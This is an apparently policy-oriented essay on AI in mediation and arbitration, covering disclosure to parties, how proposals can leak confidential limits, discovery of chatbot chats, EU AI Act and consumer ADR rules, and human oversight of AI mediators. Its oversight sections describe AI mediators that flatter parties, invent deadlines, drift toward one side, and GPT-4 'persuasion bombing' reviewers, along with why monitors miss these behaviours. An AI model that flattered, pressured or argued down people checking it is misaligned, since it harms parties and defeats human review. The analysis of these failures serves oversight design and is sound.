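Parties need to hear about the data first. They can reject a proposal after learning that software wrote it, but they can't take back a figure they have already typed. Virginia Courts' *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology*, a guide for mediators dated 31 July 2026, suggests finding out where a platform stores information, how long it keeps it and whether the system learns from it. (The guide also suggests asking a chatbot about its own privacy rules, which is risky because the chatbot may get them wrong.)

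Deleting data quickly can work against the parties. Slides from UNCITRAL (2026), the United Nations commission on trade law, describe a mediation support tool called MAIA that deletes data after five minutes of inactivity, which leaves little for a hacker or an opposing lawyer to find. But if an AI mediator did the same, a party who later suspected it of pressuring them or favouring the other side would have no record to check.

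### A contract that requires an AI process

Suppose a woman buys a £400 phone, and the terms say that any complaint must go first to the retailer's AI mediator. A year later the phone fails. The service tells her all four things before she types anything, so she is well informed. But she has little choice, because her only other option under the contract is to drop the complaint.

A customer's acceptance of the terms when she bought a phone can't count as informed consent to the AI mediator in a later dispute, because the retailer may have changed the system since the purchase. She has to receive the information about the mediator when the dispute starts.

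People required to attend mediation can still decide freely whether to settle, and courts have long ordered parties to try mediation with a human. A contract that requires AI mediation does little harm if a party can reject the first proposal and go straight to a small-claims court. It does much more harm if the party has to sit through 15 proposals first, or if an AI arbitrator takes over when the mediation fails. Even in the first case, the party loses the choice of mediator, which is part of self-determination under the Model Standards.

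Her freedom also depends on what else she can afford. Sullivan, Shack and Henry, in *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR*, ask how to avoid a system in which people with money get a human mediator and everyone else gets "a cookie-cutter AI process". Better disclosure would not solve this problem. Offering her a human mediator would, but in a dispute over a £400 phone, the mediator might well cost more than the phone. A cheaper safeguard is a button that lets her end the AI mediation at any point and leaves her free to sue.

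### A mediator who privately asks a chatbot

Suppose a human mediator has heard in private sessions that the supplier would take £3,500 and the customer would pay £6,500. She pastes both figures into a chatbot, asks for a fair settlement, gets £5,400 and sends it to both sides as her own proposal.

Slaw's *AI and ADR Neutrals* (April 2026), a Canadian column, describes three views on whether mediators should disclose their use of AI to the parties. The most common view is that AI is a professional tool like a research database, and that a mediator who takes responsibility for the result needn't mention it. Other practitioners think a general statement, perhaps in the mediation agreement, is good practice even when it isn't required. Others want disclosure when AI plays a substantive part in the analysis or the decision.

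Treating AI as an ordinary tool makes sense if the mediator had already settled on £5,000 and only wanted help with the wording. It is hard to defend if the figure came from the chatbot, because the parties came to her for her judgement. She also may not know how much the chatbot influenced her. At a conference covered in the American Arbitration Association's *The Dispute Revolution* (2025), Robyn Weinstein of Cardozo law school warned that a tool's assessment of a case could anchor the mediator who asked for it. So the mediator should ask the parties before she consults the chatbot, rather than decide afterwards whether it made a difference.

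*AI in Mediation: The Tool Is Not the Process*, a June 2026 column in Slaw, rates AI-written proposals as high risk. It would let mediators use them only for private preparation and never present them as neutral or authoritative. But its model clause for mediation agreements says only that the mediator may use AI for "limited administrative, organizational, drafting, or professional support purposes". A party who signed that clause would be unlikely to realize that a chatbot might choose the proposed settlement amount.

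One of the six community mediators in *AI and Community Mediation* (Stephens, 2025) thought parties would certainly have to opt in to AI-generated options. She also wondered whether they would feel as committed to a deal they picked from a list as to one they worked out themselves.

The mediator has a confidentiality problem even if £5,400 is a good proposal. The Singapore Mediation Centre's *Prompt Engineering for Mediators* (2026), produced with the Singapore Academy of Law and Microsoft, tells mediators to keep private-session information out of every AI tool unless they have a clear, audited business arrangement and the party's consent. Microsoft sells such arrangements, but the rule is still sensible. Removing names may not be enough because, as Slaw points out, the facts alone can identify people in a small community or a specialised industry.

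### What triggers disclosure, and who can refuse

The EU AI Act's disclosure duty applies when a person deals directly with an AI system. Guidance from professional bodies mostly covers how the neutral uses AI. For arbitrators, the main examples are the American Arbitration Association's guidance, which its conference report summarises, and the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' (Ciarb) *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025). Mediators have the International Bar Association's (IBA) *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (2025) and the Virginia guide.

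| Rule | What triggers disclosure | Can a party refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | A person deals directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious | The article gives no right to refuse |
| American Arbitration Association | An arbitrator plans to use generative AI in a way that could materially affect the process or the reasoning | The guidance itself doesn't require consent, although the conference report says it does |
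| Ciarb | An arbitrator wants to use any AI tool | Yes. If the parties disagree about a tool, the arbitrator should not use it |
| IBA | Disclosure is required or would help, in which case the guidelines supply a sample statement | The guidelines are voluntary, so they give no enforceable right |
| Virginia Courts | Technology may affect the mediation in a substantive way | Yes, at least by leaving the mediation |

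As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act applies its duty from 2 August 2026. A company that offers an AI mediator in the EU must design it so that both parties know it is an AI. The duty doesn't reach the human mediator with the £5,400 proposal, because the parties never deal with her chatbot. Nor does it require the company to say who pays. (The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems may add other duties.)

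In the IBA's broader sample statement, according to Slaw, users name their tools, refer to the terms and conditions, accept their data-protection responsibilities and confirm that they won't treat AI output as the final authority. ICFML, which certifies mediators across the Portuguese-speaking world, published its own guide to ethical AI use in November 2025. Wolters Kluwer's *The Ethics of the Co-Pilot* finds that such guides agree on the value of transparency, "though its exact shape remains contested".

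The right to refuse AI can be weaker than it looks. Ciarb's main text gives either party something close to a veto, but its longer template order lets arbitrators go ahead with a high-risk use after hearing objections if they explain in writing how they will limit the risks. The Virginia guide lets a party opt out of the mediation, which is different from keeping the mediator and refusing the software. But it also advises mediators to avoid technology that makes any party uncomfortable, so each party has a veto in practice if the mediator follows that advice.

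Some practitioners think parties shouldn't have a veto over the use of AI. Sam Prevatt of the law firm Freshfields told the American Arbitration Association's conference that objecting outright to AI would be like objecting to personal computers in 1983. The comparison seems right for proofreading, but less so for software that is given a party's secrets or used to set the amount one side pays. A veto also does less harm in mediation than in arbitration. A party who dislikes a mediation can usually walk out anyway, whereas a party to an arbitration could object repeatedly to delay a decision it expects to lose.

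### Should parties disclose their own use?

The Canada Industrial Relations Board has required parties to disclose AI use in their submissions since November 2025, according to ADRIO (2026). Guidelines from the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center leave disclosure to be decided case by case, according to *SVAMC Issues Guidelines on Use of AI in Arbitration*. Ciarb lets arbitrators order disclosure when a party's use of AI may affect the evidence or the outcome, but they may not regulate private use that doesn't interfere with the proceedings.

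Ciarb's exception for private use seems about right. The supplier doesn't have to tell the customer that it asked its accountant whether to settle, and asking a chatbot is much the same. A general duty to disclose AI use would also be nearly impossible to enforce, so it would mainly put honest parties at a disadvantage.

The case for disclosure is stronger when a party uses software to communicate with the other side. If the supplier's AI agent makes an offer, the customer may want to confirm that the supplier authorised it. The case is stronger still when a party uses software to record or transcribe what the other side says. A customer who transcribes the mediation with a phone app sends the supplier's confidential remarks to a company the supplier has never dealt with. The Virginia Courts guide tells mediators not to allow recording or transcription without everyone's consent, and to bear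 in mind that a party may be using AI secretly.

A party might also benefit from telling only the mediator that it used AI. Mediators at the American Arbitration Association's conference described people without lawyers relying on AI tools during private sessions. If the mediator knows that the supplier's estimate of a 70% chance of winning came from a chatbot, she can ask whether the supplier told the chatbot about the damaged boxes.

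It is unclear how much disclosing the use of AI changes people's behaviour. Slaw suggests that openness about AI may strengthen confidence in the process, but offers no data. Labelling replies as AI made no significant difference in the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. Bergen and Kraus instructed their AI mediator not to mention being an AI when introducing itself, so their trust ratings don't show how disclosure would affect trust.

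A small-claims court could test this by randomly giving parties either a detailed explanation of the AI's role or only a short notice. It could then compare what they confide, what they accept and whether they check the proposal with anyone else. Lower trust wouldn't necessarily be a bad result. Disclosure would have served its purpose if the supplier decided to get a second opinion after learning that a chatbot picked £5,400.

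### How an offer can reveal a secret

An AI mediator that never repeats a word from a private session can still give secrets away through its proposals. Suppose it asks each side for its limit in confidence and always proposes the midpoint:

proposal = (supplier's limit + customer's limit) / 2

With limits of £3,500 and £6,500, it proposes £5,000. The supplier knows its own limit, so it can work backwards:

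customer's limit = 2 × £5,000 − £3,500 = £6,500

The supplier can now reject the proposal and hold out for £6,400.

The supplier has to know the rule to do this exactly. It might find the rule in the service's explanation, and a business with thousands of disputes could work it out from experience. The supplier can make a rougher guess without knowing the rule. If the mediator proposes only terms that it predicts both sides will accept, the supplier can infer from a proposal of £5,900 that the customer will probably pay at least that much.

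A party can also gain by lying under the same rule. If the supplier falsely gives its limit as £5,500, the mediator proposes £6,000, and the supplier can still work out that the customer would pay £6,500. If the customer also lies, claiming it will pay at most £4,500, the mediator finds no overlap between the stated limits and may send them to court, even though a deal was possible.

A mediator's suggestions can also reveal a party's priorities. Suppose the customer confides that it needs replacement goods within a week and cares less about the price. If the mediator then suggests that the customer pay £5,800 and get the goods by Friday, the supplier can guess that the customer needs them quickly and ask for £6,300. This is hard to avoid, because finding such trades is one of the main reasons to confide in a mediator. The AI mediator in Hale and Gratch's jersey experiment often suggested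 trade-offs, and each suggestion may have hinted at what a party wanted.

Votes can also reveal what a party is willing to accept. Adri shows each party how the other voted. If the supplier rejects £5,000 and sees that the customer accepted it, the supplier knows that the customer will pay at least £5,000. It could then keep rejecting higher proposals until the customer refuses one. A service can prevent this by showing the votes only when both sides accept.

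A developer could also shift the midpoint up or down by a random amount of up to £500. One proposal would then reveal the customer's limit only to within £1,000. But if the mediator drew a new random amount for each of 15 proposals, the supplier could average the proposals and usually estimate the limit to within £300. The mediator should therefore draw the amount once and keep it for the whole dispute.

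A safer method is to base proposals only on evidence that both sides have seen. If the mediator proposes £5,000 because a judge would probably find the case evenly balanced, the proposal reveals nothing about either side's limit. But the mediator may then propose £5,000 to a customer who has already said in confidence that it can't pay more than £4,500. If the mediator keeps quiet to avoid this, the supplier may infer something from its silence.

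Human mediators leak confidential information in the same ways, but an AI mediator is much easier to test. The developer can leave the supplier's side of the dispute unchanged, lower the customer's secret limit from £6,500 to £5,500 and compare the proposals the supplier receives. If the proposal falls from £5,000 to £4,500, half of the change in the customer's limit is showing up in what the supplier sees.

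The developer should run the same test on the mediator's messages, since many of the negotiating agents in Liu's experiments stated their client's limit outright. Using a separate copy of the model for each party's private session would help, as long as each copy passes on only what its party has agreed to share.

### Can the other side demand the chats?

If the supplier asked a chatbot whether accepting £3,500 would be a mistake, the customer would find that conversation very useful. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, which can include chatbot records.

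Two protections might apply. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material that a party or its lawyer prepares because of a lawsuit. Showing work product to an outsider doesn't usually end the protection unless the material is likely to reach the opponent. A chatbot isn't a lawyer, so work product is generally the better argument.

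In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan case, Sohyon Warner sued her former employer for discrimination and represented herself after her relationship with her lawyer broke down. The employer demanded "all documents and information" about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit, according to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*. On 10 February 2026, the court rejected the demand. It reasoned that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", so typing something into ChatGPT did not disclose it to an adversary, as Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* explains.

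On the same day, a federal judge in New York ruled the other way in *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal case about a defendant's conversations with Claude. According to Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product*, this was partly because the consumer version of Claude potentially exposed those conversations to the company that runs it. The defendant had also acted without direction from a lawyer. Schwinger's *In initial rulings, US federal courts split* (2026) suggests that differences in the facts may explain the two results.

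Later civil rulings have mostly favoured the person using the chatbot. Bean Kinney's *AI Discovery After Heppner* reports that in March, a Colorado court in *Morgan v. V2X* protected the AI material of a man who represented himself, because such a litigant is "simultaneously the party and the advocate". A Texas court also protected a ChatGPT consultation in a commercial dispute, according to Gil (2026) in the Israeli newspaper Globes (*התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?*).

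These rulings may protect people without lawyers better than people with them. An employee who represents herself can probably keep her chatbot conversations private, but one who has a lawyer and asks a chatbot about the case without telling him may have to hand hers over if a court follows *Heppner*. She might also lose the privilege in her lawyer's advice by pasting it into the chatbot, as Dela Torre allegedly did.

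None of these trial-court rulings binds other judges, and work-product protection has limits. A customer who complains to a chatbot on the day the goods arrive may not yet be preparing for a lawsuit, so the protection may not apply. A court can also order a party to hand over some work product if the other side has a substantial need for it and can't reasonably get the same information elsewhere. The opponent may instead seek the chats from the chatbot's operator. In *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York case, one side subpoenaed OpenAI for the ChatGPT prompts of a defendant without a lawyer, according to Bean Kinney.

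Courts have been stricter about the other side's confidential information. *Morgan v. V2X Decision Marks Signals a Turning Point* (Smith, 2026) reports that the court in *Morgan* also barred the parties from putting confidential material into an AI tool unless the provider's contract stops it from training on the data. On 2 December 2026, a Kansas magistrate judge went further in *Airbnb v. Tillman*. Alan Tillman, who had no lawyer, had given OpenAI's coding agent Codex access to a folder containing Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he hadn't uploaded anything because the files stayed on his own drive. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports the judge's ruling that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files to it, and that Tillman had broken the court's confidentiality order.

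### Where mediation confidentiality runs out

Mediation has its own confidentiality rules, but lawmakers wrote most of them with human mediators in mind. The Uniform Mediation Act, a model law that about a dozen American states have adopted, protects statements people make during a mediation or in order to take part in one. It defines a mediator as "an individual who conducts a mediation". If a human mediator uses an AI assistant, the Act still applies to the mediation. If an AI system mediates alone, a court could decide that no individual conducted the mediation and that the Act therefore does not protect what the parties typed.

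The supplier's preparation with its own chatbot is also a difficult case. The supplier's question about accepting £3,500 was arguably a statement for the purpose of taking part in a mediation, but the chatbot had no role in that mediation, and a court might see the conversation as ordinary private research. English law has a similar gap. Its "without prejudice" rule generally stops settlement talks between the parties from being used as evidence in court, but the supplier wasn't talking to the customer, so it would have to rely on the separate privilege for material prepared for litigation.

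The parties can fill some of these gaps by contract. They can agree not to demand each other's chats or use them in court, and the company behind an AI mediator can promise to keep the private sessions confidential. But a promise between the supplier and the customer doesn't bind anyone else. If the supplier's insurer later sues over the same faulty goods, it can still ask a court for the records.

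## Human oversight: what is required and whether it works

An obvious response to a flattering, biased or mistaken AI mediator is to have a person check its work. Dyspute.ai moved toward this after testers said they wanted a human somewhere in the process. But that person's role could range from reading every message before it goes out to answering an email after the parties have signed.

### Three kinds of oversight

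Prior approval means a person must read and accept everything the AI writes before the parties see it. Live monitoring means the AI mediator deals with the parties directly while a person watches and can correct it, take over or stop it. Review on request means a person looks at the dispute only if a party asks afterwards.

| Problem | Prior approval | Live monitoring | Review on request |
|---|---|---|---|
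| False statement of law | Catches it if the reviewer knows the law | Catches it if someone is reading at the time | Catches it if a party becomes suspicious |
| Flattery | Mostly misses it, because each message looks harmless | Can catch it over a whole conversation | Mostly misses it, because flattered people don't complain |
| Bias between the parties | Catches only blatant cases | Catches only blatant cases | Catches only blatant cases |
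| Pressure to settle | Catches an invented deadline, but may miss repetition | Best placed to catch it | Can catch it from the record, after the party has given in |

These are judgements about what each arrangement could catch if the person does the job properly. A reviewer without legal training may well approve a message wrongly telling the supplier that its business customer had 30 days to return the goods. Nobody can detect a £400 bias by reading one dispute, however carefully.

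Dyspute.ai's product allows live monitoring, since the mediation provider's staff can read everything and step in. But they may not do so in practice. For example, if a provider has one employee and 200 open mediations, its oversight will be closer to review on request than to live monitoring.

None of this oversight helps a person who consults a chatbot at home, such as a supplier who asks ChatGPT about its claim, because that person is the only human checking the answer.

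### The EU's high-risk category

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that help a court research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and systems that alternative dispute resolution (ADR) bodies use in similar ways. ADR means settling disputes outside court, for example through arbitration, mediation or an ombudsman. According to *Recital 61*, in the Act's preamble, an ADR tool is high-risk when the outcome of the proceedings has legal effects for the parties.

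This leaves out most AI mediators. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a tool falls outside the category if the procedure ends in a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation. Adri and Molly would therefore fall outside it if their owners offered them in the EU. So would tools that parties and their lawyers use on their own behalf, such as the supplier's chatbot or Mighty's negotiating agent.

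The reasoning is a little odd, because a signed settlement is normally an enforceable contract. The Commission presumably means that the procedure itself doesn't impose an outcome, since either party could have refused to settle. That distinguishes it from arbitration, but the reasoning treats the power to refuse as enough protection. The wife who believes the pension belongs to her husband can refuse his $40,000, but she doesn't know that she has a reason to.

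Some services are hard to classify. EU law lets the parties to a mediation ask a court or another authority to make their agreement enforceable, which gives it the force of a judgment. The European Commission mentions this possibility but leaves the question of legal effects to national law and the individual case. A developer can't know in advance which couples will ask. A consumer complaints scheme does meet the legal-effects condition, even if its decisions bind only the trader. If a scheme mediates first and then imposes a decision, the developer of an AI system that assesses the case at both stages would be wise to treat the whole system as high-risk.

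The developer's intended purpose determines whether a system is high-risk, so adding human oversight does not change its category. Software that drafts small-claims judgments stays high-risk even if a judge signs every one. Exceptions cover narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks and improvements to work a person has already finished, such as proofreading. A company can't avoid the rules by splitting its system into harmless-looking parts, because the parts are assessed together under the Commission's draft.

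The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the oversight duty for high-risk systems. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This duty is closest to live monitoring. The article doesn't require a person to approve every output, and it requires confirmation by two people only for certain kinds of biometric identification.

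The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes courts and ADR. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although developers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore launch an AI arbitrator in November 2027 and remain exempt for as long as it made no significant design changes. Developers now release new language models every few months, so how long the exemption lasts in practice depends largely on whether switching to a newer model counts as a significant change.

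### A right to human review in consumer disputes

*Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025) covers some of the mediation tools that the AI Act leaves out. It applies when an ADR body uses automated means in its decision-making. The body must tell the parties in advance, and either party can ask for a qualified person from that body to review the outcome. The directive applies whether the body imposes a solution, proposes one or only brings the parties together. It isn't limited to AI, so a program that applies fixed rules could count too.

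The directive also covers only disputes between consumers and traders, which excludes the supplier and its business customer. It applies only to ADR bodies that a national authority has officially listed, not to a retailer's own complaints system. Even if the woman with the £400 phone lived in the EU, the directive would not give her the right to have a human review what the retailer's AI mediator did.

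It is also unclear how the right would work in mediation. Under the directive, decision-making includes steps that influence the decision on the outcome and excludes purely administrative work. An AI mediator that proposes a €300 refund influences the outcome, but the parties make the decision. If the consumer accepts the €300 and then asks for a review, the directive doesn't specify whether the reviewer can change the terms or only comment on them.

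A business that often uses the same dispute resolution body may benefit more from the right to human review than its customers do. After a few hundred complaints, it will know which outcomes human reviewers tend to change and can request a review only in those cases. A consumer with one complaint doesn't know whether an outcome of €300 is unusual. The body could reduce this advantage by having a person review a random sample of outcomes, whether or not anyone asks.

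EU countries have until 20 March 2028 to adopt national rules and must apply them from 20 September 2028.

### Guidance from CEPEJ and the NCTDR

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, has a commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ). CEPEJ's *Guidelines on Online Alternative Dispute Resolution* (2023) don't make clear whether an AI mediator may work alone. They present AI in mediation "not as a substitute to human mediators" but as a tool that assists them, which would rule this out if taken seriously. But they also define alternative dispute resolution as including processes based on "fully or partially automated tools".

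The CEPEJ guidelines are more specific about the parties' choices. Taking part should be voluntary and should never take away anyone's right to go to court, and the parties should know whether AI has a role in resolving the case. CEPEJ also suggests that a vulnerable party could have help from a neutral person who has no other part in the process. For example, this person could check that a tenant with a cognitive disability understands a proposal before accepting it. The guidelines do not cover arbitration.

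In April 2026, the National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution (NCTDR) announced guidance on AI for mediators, arbitrators, lawyers and judges, which it wrote with the International Council for Online Dispute Resolution. According to UMass Amherst (2026), where the NCTDR is based, the guidance calls for consistent human oversight, makes practitioners responsible for decisions they reach with AI's help, and includes a checklist of questions to ask before using a tool. Being responsible gives mediators a reason to check the AI's work, but they may still lack the time or legal knowledge to do it well.

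| Text | Binding? | Does it cover a private AI mediator? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Generally not, if the result is a voluntary agreement |
| EU consumer dispute directive | Yes, through national laws that apply from 20 September 2028 | Only if a listed ADR body uses it in a consumer dispute |
| European Commission draft guidelines | No, they interpret the AI Act | They explain why most fall outside |
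| CEPEJ guidelines | No | Yes, as advice |
| NCTDR guidance | No | Yes, as advice |

A company that offers an AI mediator for tenancy or business disputes may therefore have no binding duty under any of these texts to put a person in charge of it.

### When a human signs the AI's decision

The best-known example of prior approval comes from arbitration. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched an AI Arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. Both parties must agree to use it. The system summarises their claims and evidence, and they can correct the summary. It then assesses the merits and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the final award. Because this is arbitration rather than mediation, the losing party can't refuse the result.

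Prior approval suits this setting because the reviewer is a trained arbitrator with one document to check against a fixed set of papers, and the parties have already had a chance to correct the facts. An AI mediator is harder to review because it sends dozens of short messages, some in private sessions, and no final document shows how it steered the parties. Even in arbitration, the reviewer may anchor on the draft. Someone who reads a well-argued award for the builder before forming a view is likely to look for reasons to agree with it.

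The system would probably be high-risk if the AAA offered it for disputes in the EU, like software that drafts judgments. In July 2026, sixteen arbitration institutions, including the AAA's international centre, asked the European Commission to apply the high-risk duties to AI that arbitrators use to decide cases, and not to institutions' administrative tools. They argued that institutions only administer cases (SCC Arbitration Institute, 2026). That argument is reasonable for software that schedules hearings, but weaker when the institution supplies the software that drafts the award.

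A party has accused a human arbitrator of letting ChatGPT decide a case. John LaPaglia brought claims against Valve, which runs the Steam game store, and an American Arbitration Association arbitrator ruled for Valve in January 2025. That April, LaPaglia (2025), in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, asked a federal court in California to throw out the award. He argued that his contract promised a neutral arbitrator who would give written reasons, and that an arbitrator can't delegate that job to another person or an AI.

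LaPaglia's evidence was circumstantial. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* reports that the 29-page award came 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays. LaPaglia alleged that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing in the past and wanted to finish before a trip. The award also contained claims that LaPaglia said were nowhere in the record, including one about horror content on Roblox, a children's game platform. A law clerk had asked ChatGPT whether the Roblox paragraph looked like AI writing, and ChatGPT answered yes.

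Valve objected that LaPaglia's only purported evidence was the ChatGPT test. It added that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's arbitration lawyer for citing cases that AI had invented, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025). The court dismissed the petition in December 2025 without deciding whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether that would have mattered. Bloomberg Government explains that the case raised no question of federal law and fell short of the $75,000 needed to bring it in federal court on other grounds.

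ChatGPT's opinion about the paragraph is nearly worthless, since chatbots can't reliably recognise AI writing. The unexplained facts are better evidence, but a human arbitrator can also add facts from memory that nobody put in evidence. LaPaglia could see only the finished award, which would look much the same whether the arbitrator had written it, edited an AI draft or signed one unchanged.

An institution could make this easier to check by having the arbitrator write a short provisional view before seeing the AI's draft, and saving both with timestamps. A human mediator who asks a chatbot for a settlement figure could do the same. If she wrote down £5,000 before the chatbot suggested £5,400, and then proposed £5,400, she would at least have to explain the change to herself.

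### Do people catch the AI's mistakes?

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer and could consult an AI assistant. The researchers secretly controlled whether the assistant was right. In the first experiment, access to a correct assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with having no assistant, while access to a wrong one lowered it by 15 points. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

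Relying on the assistant wasn't necessarily foolish. If it is right in a share *a* of cases, and the two effects simply average out, the change in accuracy is:

25a − 15(1 − a) = 40a − 15

This is positive whenever the assistant is right more than 37.5% of the time. But a reviewer's job is to catch the AI's mistakes, and when the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have done alone.

In another of the experiments, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and gave them feedback, but the pattern still didn't disappear. Paying reviewers properly may therefore not be enough to solve the problem. However, the participants were members of the public doing short puzzles. A housing lawyer checking a statement about deposits can compare it with what they already know, and might do much better.

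Questioning the AI may not help either. Randazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, studied Boston Consulting Group consultants' chats with GPT-4 about a business problem. When the consultants checked its facts, pointed out errors or pushed back, GPT-4 often argued more forcefully for its original answer and offered more data to support it. Randazzo and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing".

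The finding is about GPT-4, which is now very old, and defending an answer with more evidence is the right response if the answer is correct. The finding also seems to conflict with sycophantic models' tendency to abandon correct answers under pressure. But both behaviours are reasons not to check an AI by arguing with it, because whether it holds firm or gives way is poor evidence of whether it was right. A reviewer who doubts a statement about tenancy deposits should look up the law outside the chat.

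The AI Act deals with over-reliance mainly by requiring developers to enable overseers to stay aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on developers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance. The criticism is especially fair about context, because a developer can put a warning on the screen, but the mediation company decides whether one employee has to approve 50 messages a day or 500.

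Regulators will also need a way to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but not that people would use it when they should.

A mediation company could test its reviewers fairly cheaply by slipping 100 false statements of law into the drafts they see over several months, and blocking any that they approve before they reach a party. If the reviewers caught 60, their true detection rate would probably lie between 50% and 70%. The company should do this during normal work, because reviewers who know they are taking a test will read more carefully. It would also need a separate test for flattery, which rarely shows up in a single draft.

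### How a slant builds over a session

Suppose an AI mediator sends the supplier 20 encouraging messages over a week. One praises its delivery records, and another remarks that four months is a long time to wait. Each message raises the supplier's estimate of its chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth £100 on a £10,000 claim. No sensible reviewer would reject any one of them, but together they raise the estimate from 50% to 70%. If 15 similar messages to the customer lower its estimate of the supplier's chance from 50% to 35%, the bargaining zone disappears, as it would if each side had consulted a flattering chatbot.

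Proposals can drift in the same way. An AI mediator might start at £5,000 and move each new proposal £60 toward the customer because the supplier concedes more readily. The fifteenth proposal would be £4,160. A reviewer who compares each proposal only with the previous one would see small, ordinary concessions.

With prior approval, the reviewer also sees only what the AI wrote. If the mediator never asks the supplier about the driver's email, the reviewer has no message to reject. And if different people review the two private sessions, neither will notice that the mediator told both parties they had the better case.

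Counting affirming messages across a whole session works better than checking each message separately. In Bergen and Kraus's roommate experiment, an AI critic approved nearly every message, although the AI mediator affirmed students in 37% of its messages and the human mediators in only 19%. A single affirming message is weak evidence of which kind of mediator wrote it. But if a session had 40 messages, each with the same independent chance of being affirming, flagging sessions with 12 or more affirming messages would catch about 85% of sessions at the AI's rate and wrongly flag about 6% of sessions at the human rate.

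An upset party will get several kind messages in a row, so real messages aren't independent and the actual error rates would be higher. The count also doesn't separate sympathy from flattery. Comparing the two private sessions would be more useful, for instance by counting how often the mediator raised a weakness in each party's case. If it raised six with the customer and none with the supplier, a person should read both sessions before the next proposal goes out, to check whether the supplier's case is simply stronger.

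### Audits, incident reports and limits on use

A swap-test audit detects a small bias between groups much better than a session-level monitor does, and it doesn't depend on a reviewer staying alert. But an audit covers only the features that someone thought to swap, and it goes out of date when the developer changes the model. It also won't stop the mediator from inventing a deadline in a later session.

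Incident reports can reveal problems nobody thought to test for. If three tenants in different cities complain that an AI mediator gave them the same wrong deadline, a regulator that collects reports can see a pattern that no single tenant could. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes draft guidance on reporting serious incidents with high-risk AI. An AI mediator outside the high-risk category wouldn't be covered, but a court or mediation association could require incident reports as a condition of recommending it. People only report errors they notice, so a supplier who is happy with a £4,000 settlement won't file a report even if the mediator's error made it too low.

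Another option is to let AI mediate alone only in small disputes. Adri has a cap of $25,000, although it doesn't restrict when the system can work without a human. A cap is easy to enforce and limits the worst losses. But the same sum matters more to some people than to others. £20,000 is trivial to an insurer, while an £800 deposit may be a month's food for a tenant.

Limiting AI mediators by type of dispute addresses some of these problems. Rules could require a human when a settlement affects where a child lives or whether someone keeps their home, whatever sum is involved. An AI mediator could work alone when two businesses of similar size dispute an invoice. The categories will be crude, since some divorces are friendly and some invoice disputes involve threats.

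### Referring a dispute to a person

Coercion is the clearest reason to hand a dispute to a human. AFCC's standards for family mediators require them to suspend or end a mediation that seems headed for an unconscionable agreement, and an AI mediator could at least stop and call in a human. Possible triggers include a threat in a message, a party asking whether they are allowed to say no, and a string of concessions from one side with nothing in return. Another could be a large imbalance of power, such as when a landlord with a lawyer faces a tenant who struggles to follow the proposals.

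The worst cases of abuse may not show in what the parties type. A woman whose husband controls her phone won't type that she is afraid of him, and he may be typing her answers himself. In family disputes, it would be safer for a person to speak to each party alone before the AI mediation starts. A button for requesting a human also helps, provided the other party can't see who pressed it.

Automatic referral will also produce many false alarms. In an invented example, 50 out of 1,000 disputes involve coercion, and the AI mediator detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It refers 40 of the coercion cases to a human and misses 10. It also refers 95 disputes without coercion, so most of the 135 referrals are mistakes. That seems acceptable if a mistaken referral only means a conversation with a mediator, but less so if the parties have to start again and pay more.

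The human also has to do more than look over the AI's latest proposal. If the supplier has spent a week hearing that its case is excellent, a mediator who takes over on the last day will face a supplier that expects far too much. She needs the full record of both private sessions, which the parties have to agree beforehand to share with her, and enough time to ask the questions the AI didn't.

### Can a cheap service afford it?

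Human oversight costs money, and the main attraction of an AI mediator is its low price. Suppose the mediator sends 60 messages in a dispute, and a reviewer who costs £40 an hour spends two minutes approving each one before it is sent. The review then takes two hours and costs £80. Simply Resolved charges £25 a side, or £50 in total, so the reviewer alone would cost more than the parties pay. The parties would also have to wait for each message, and would lose much of the convenience of a mediator that replies at any hour.

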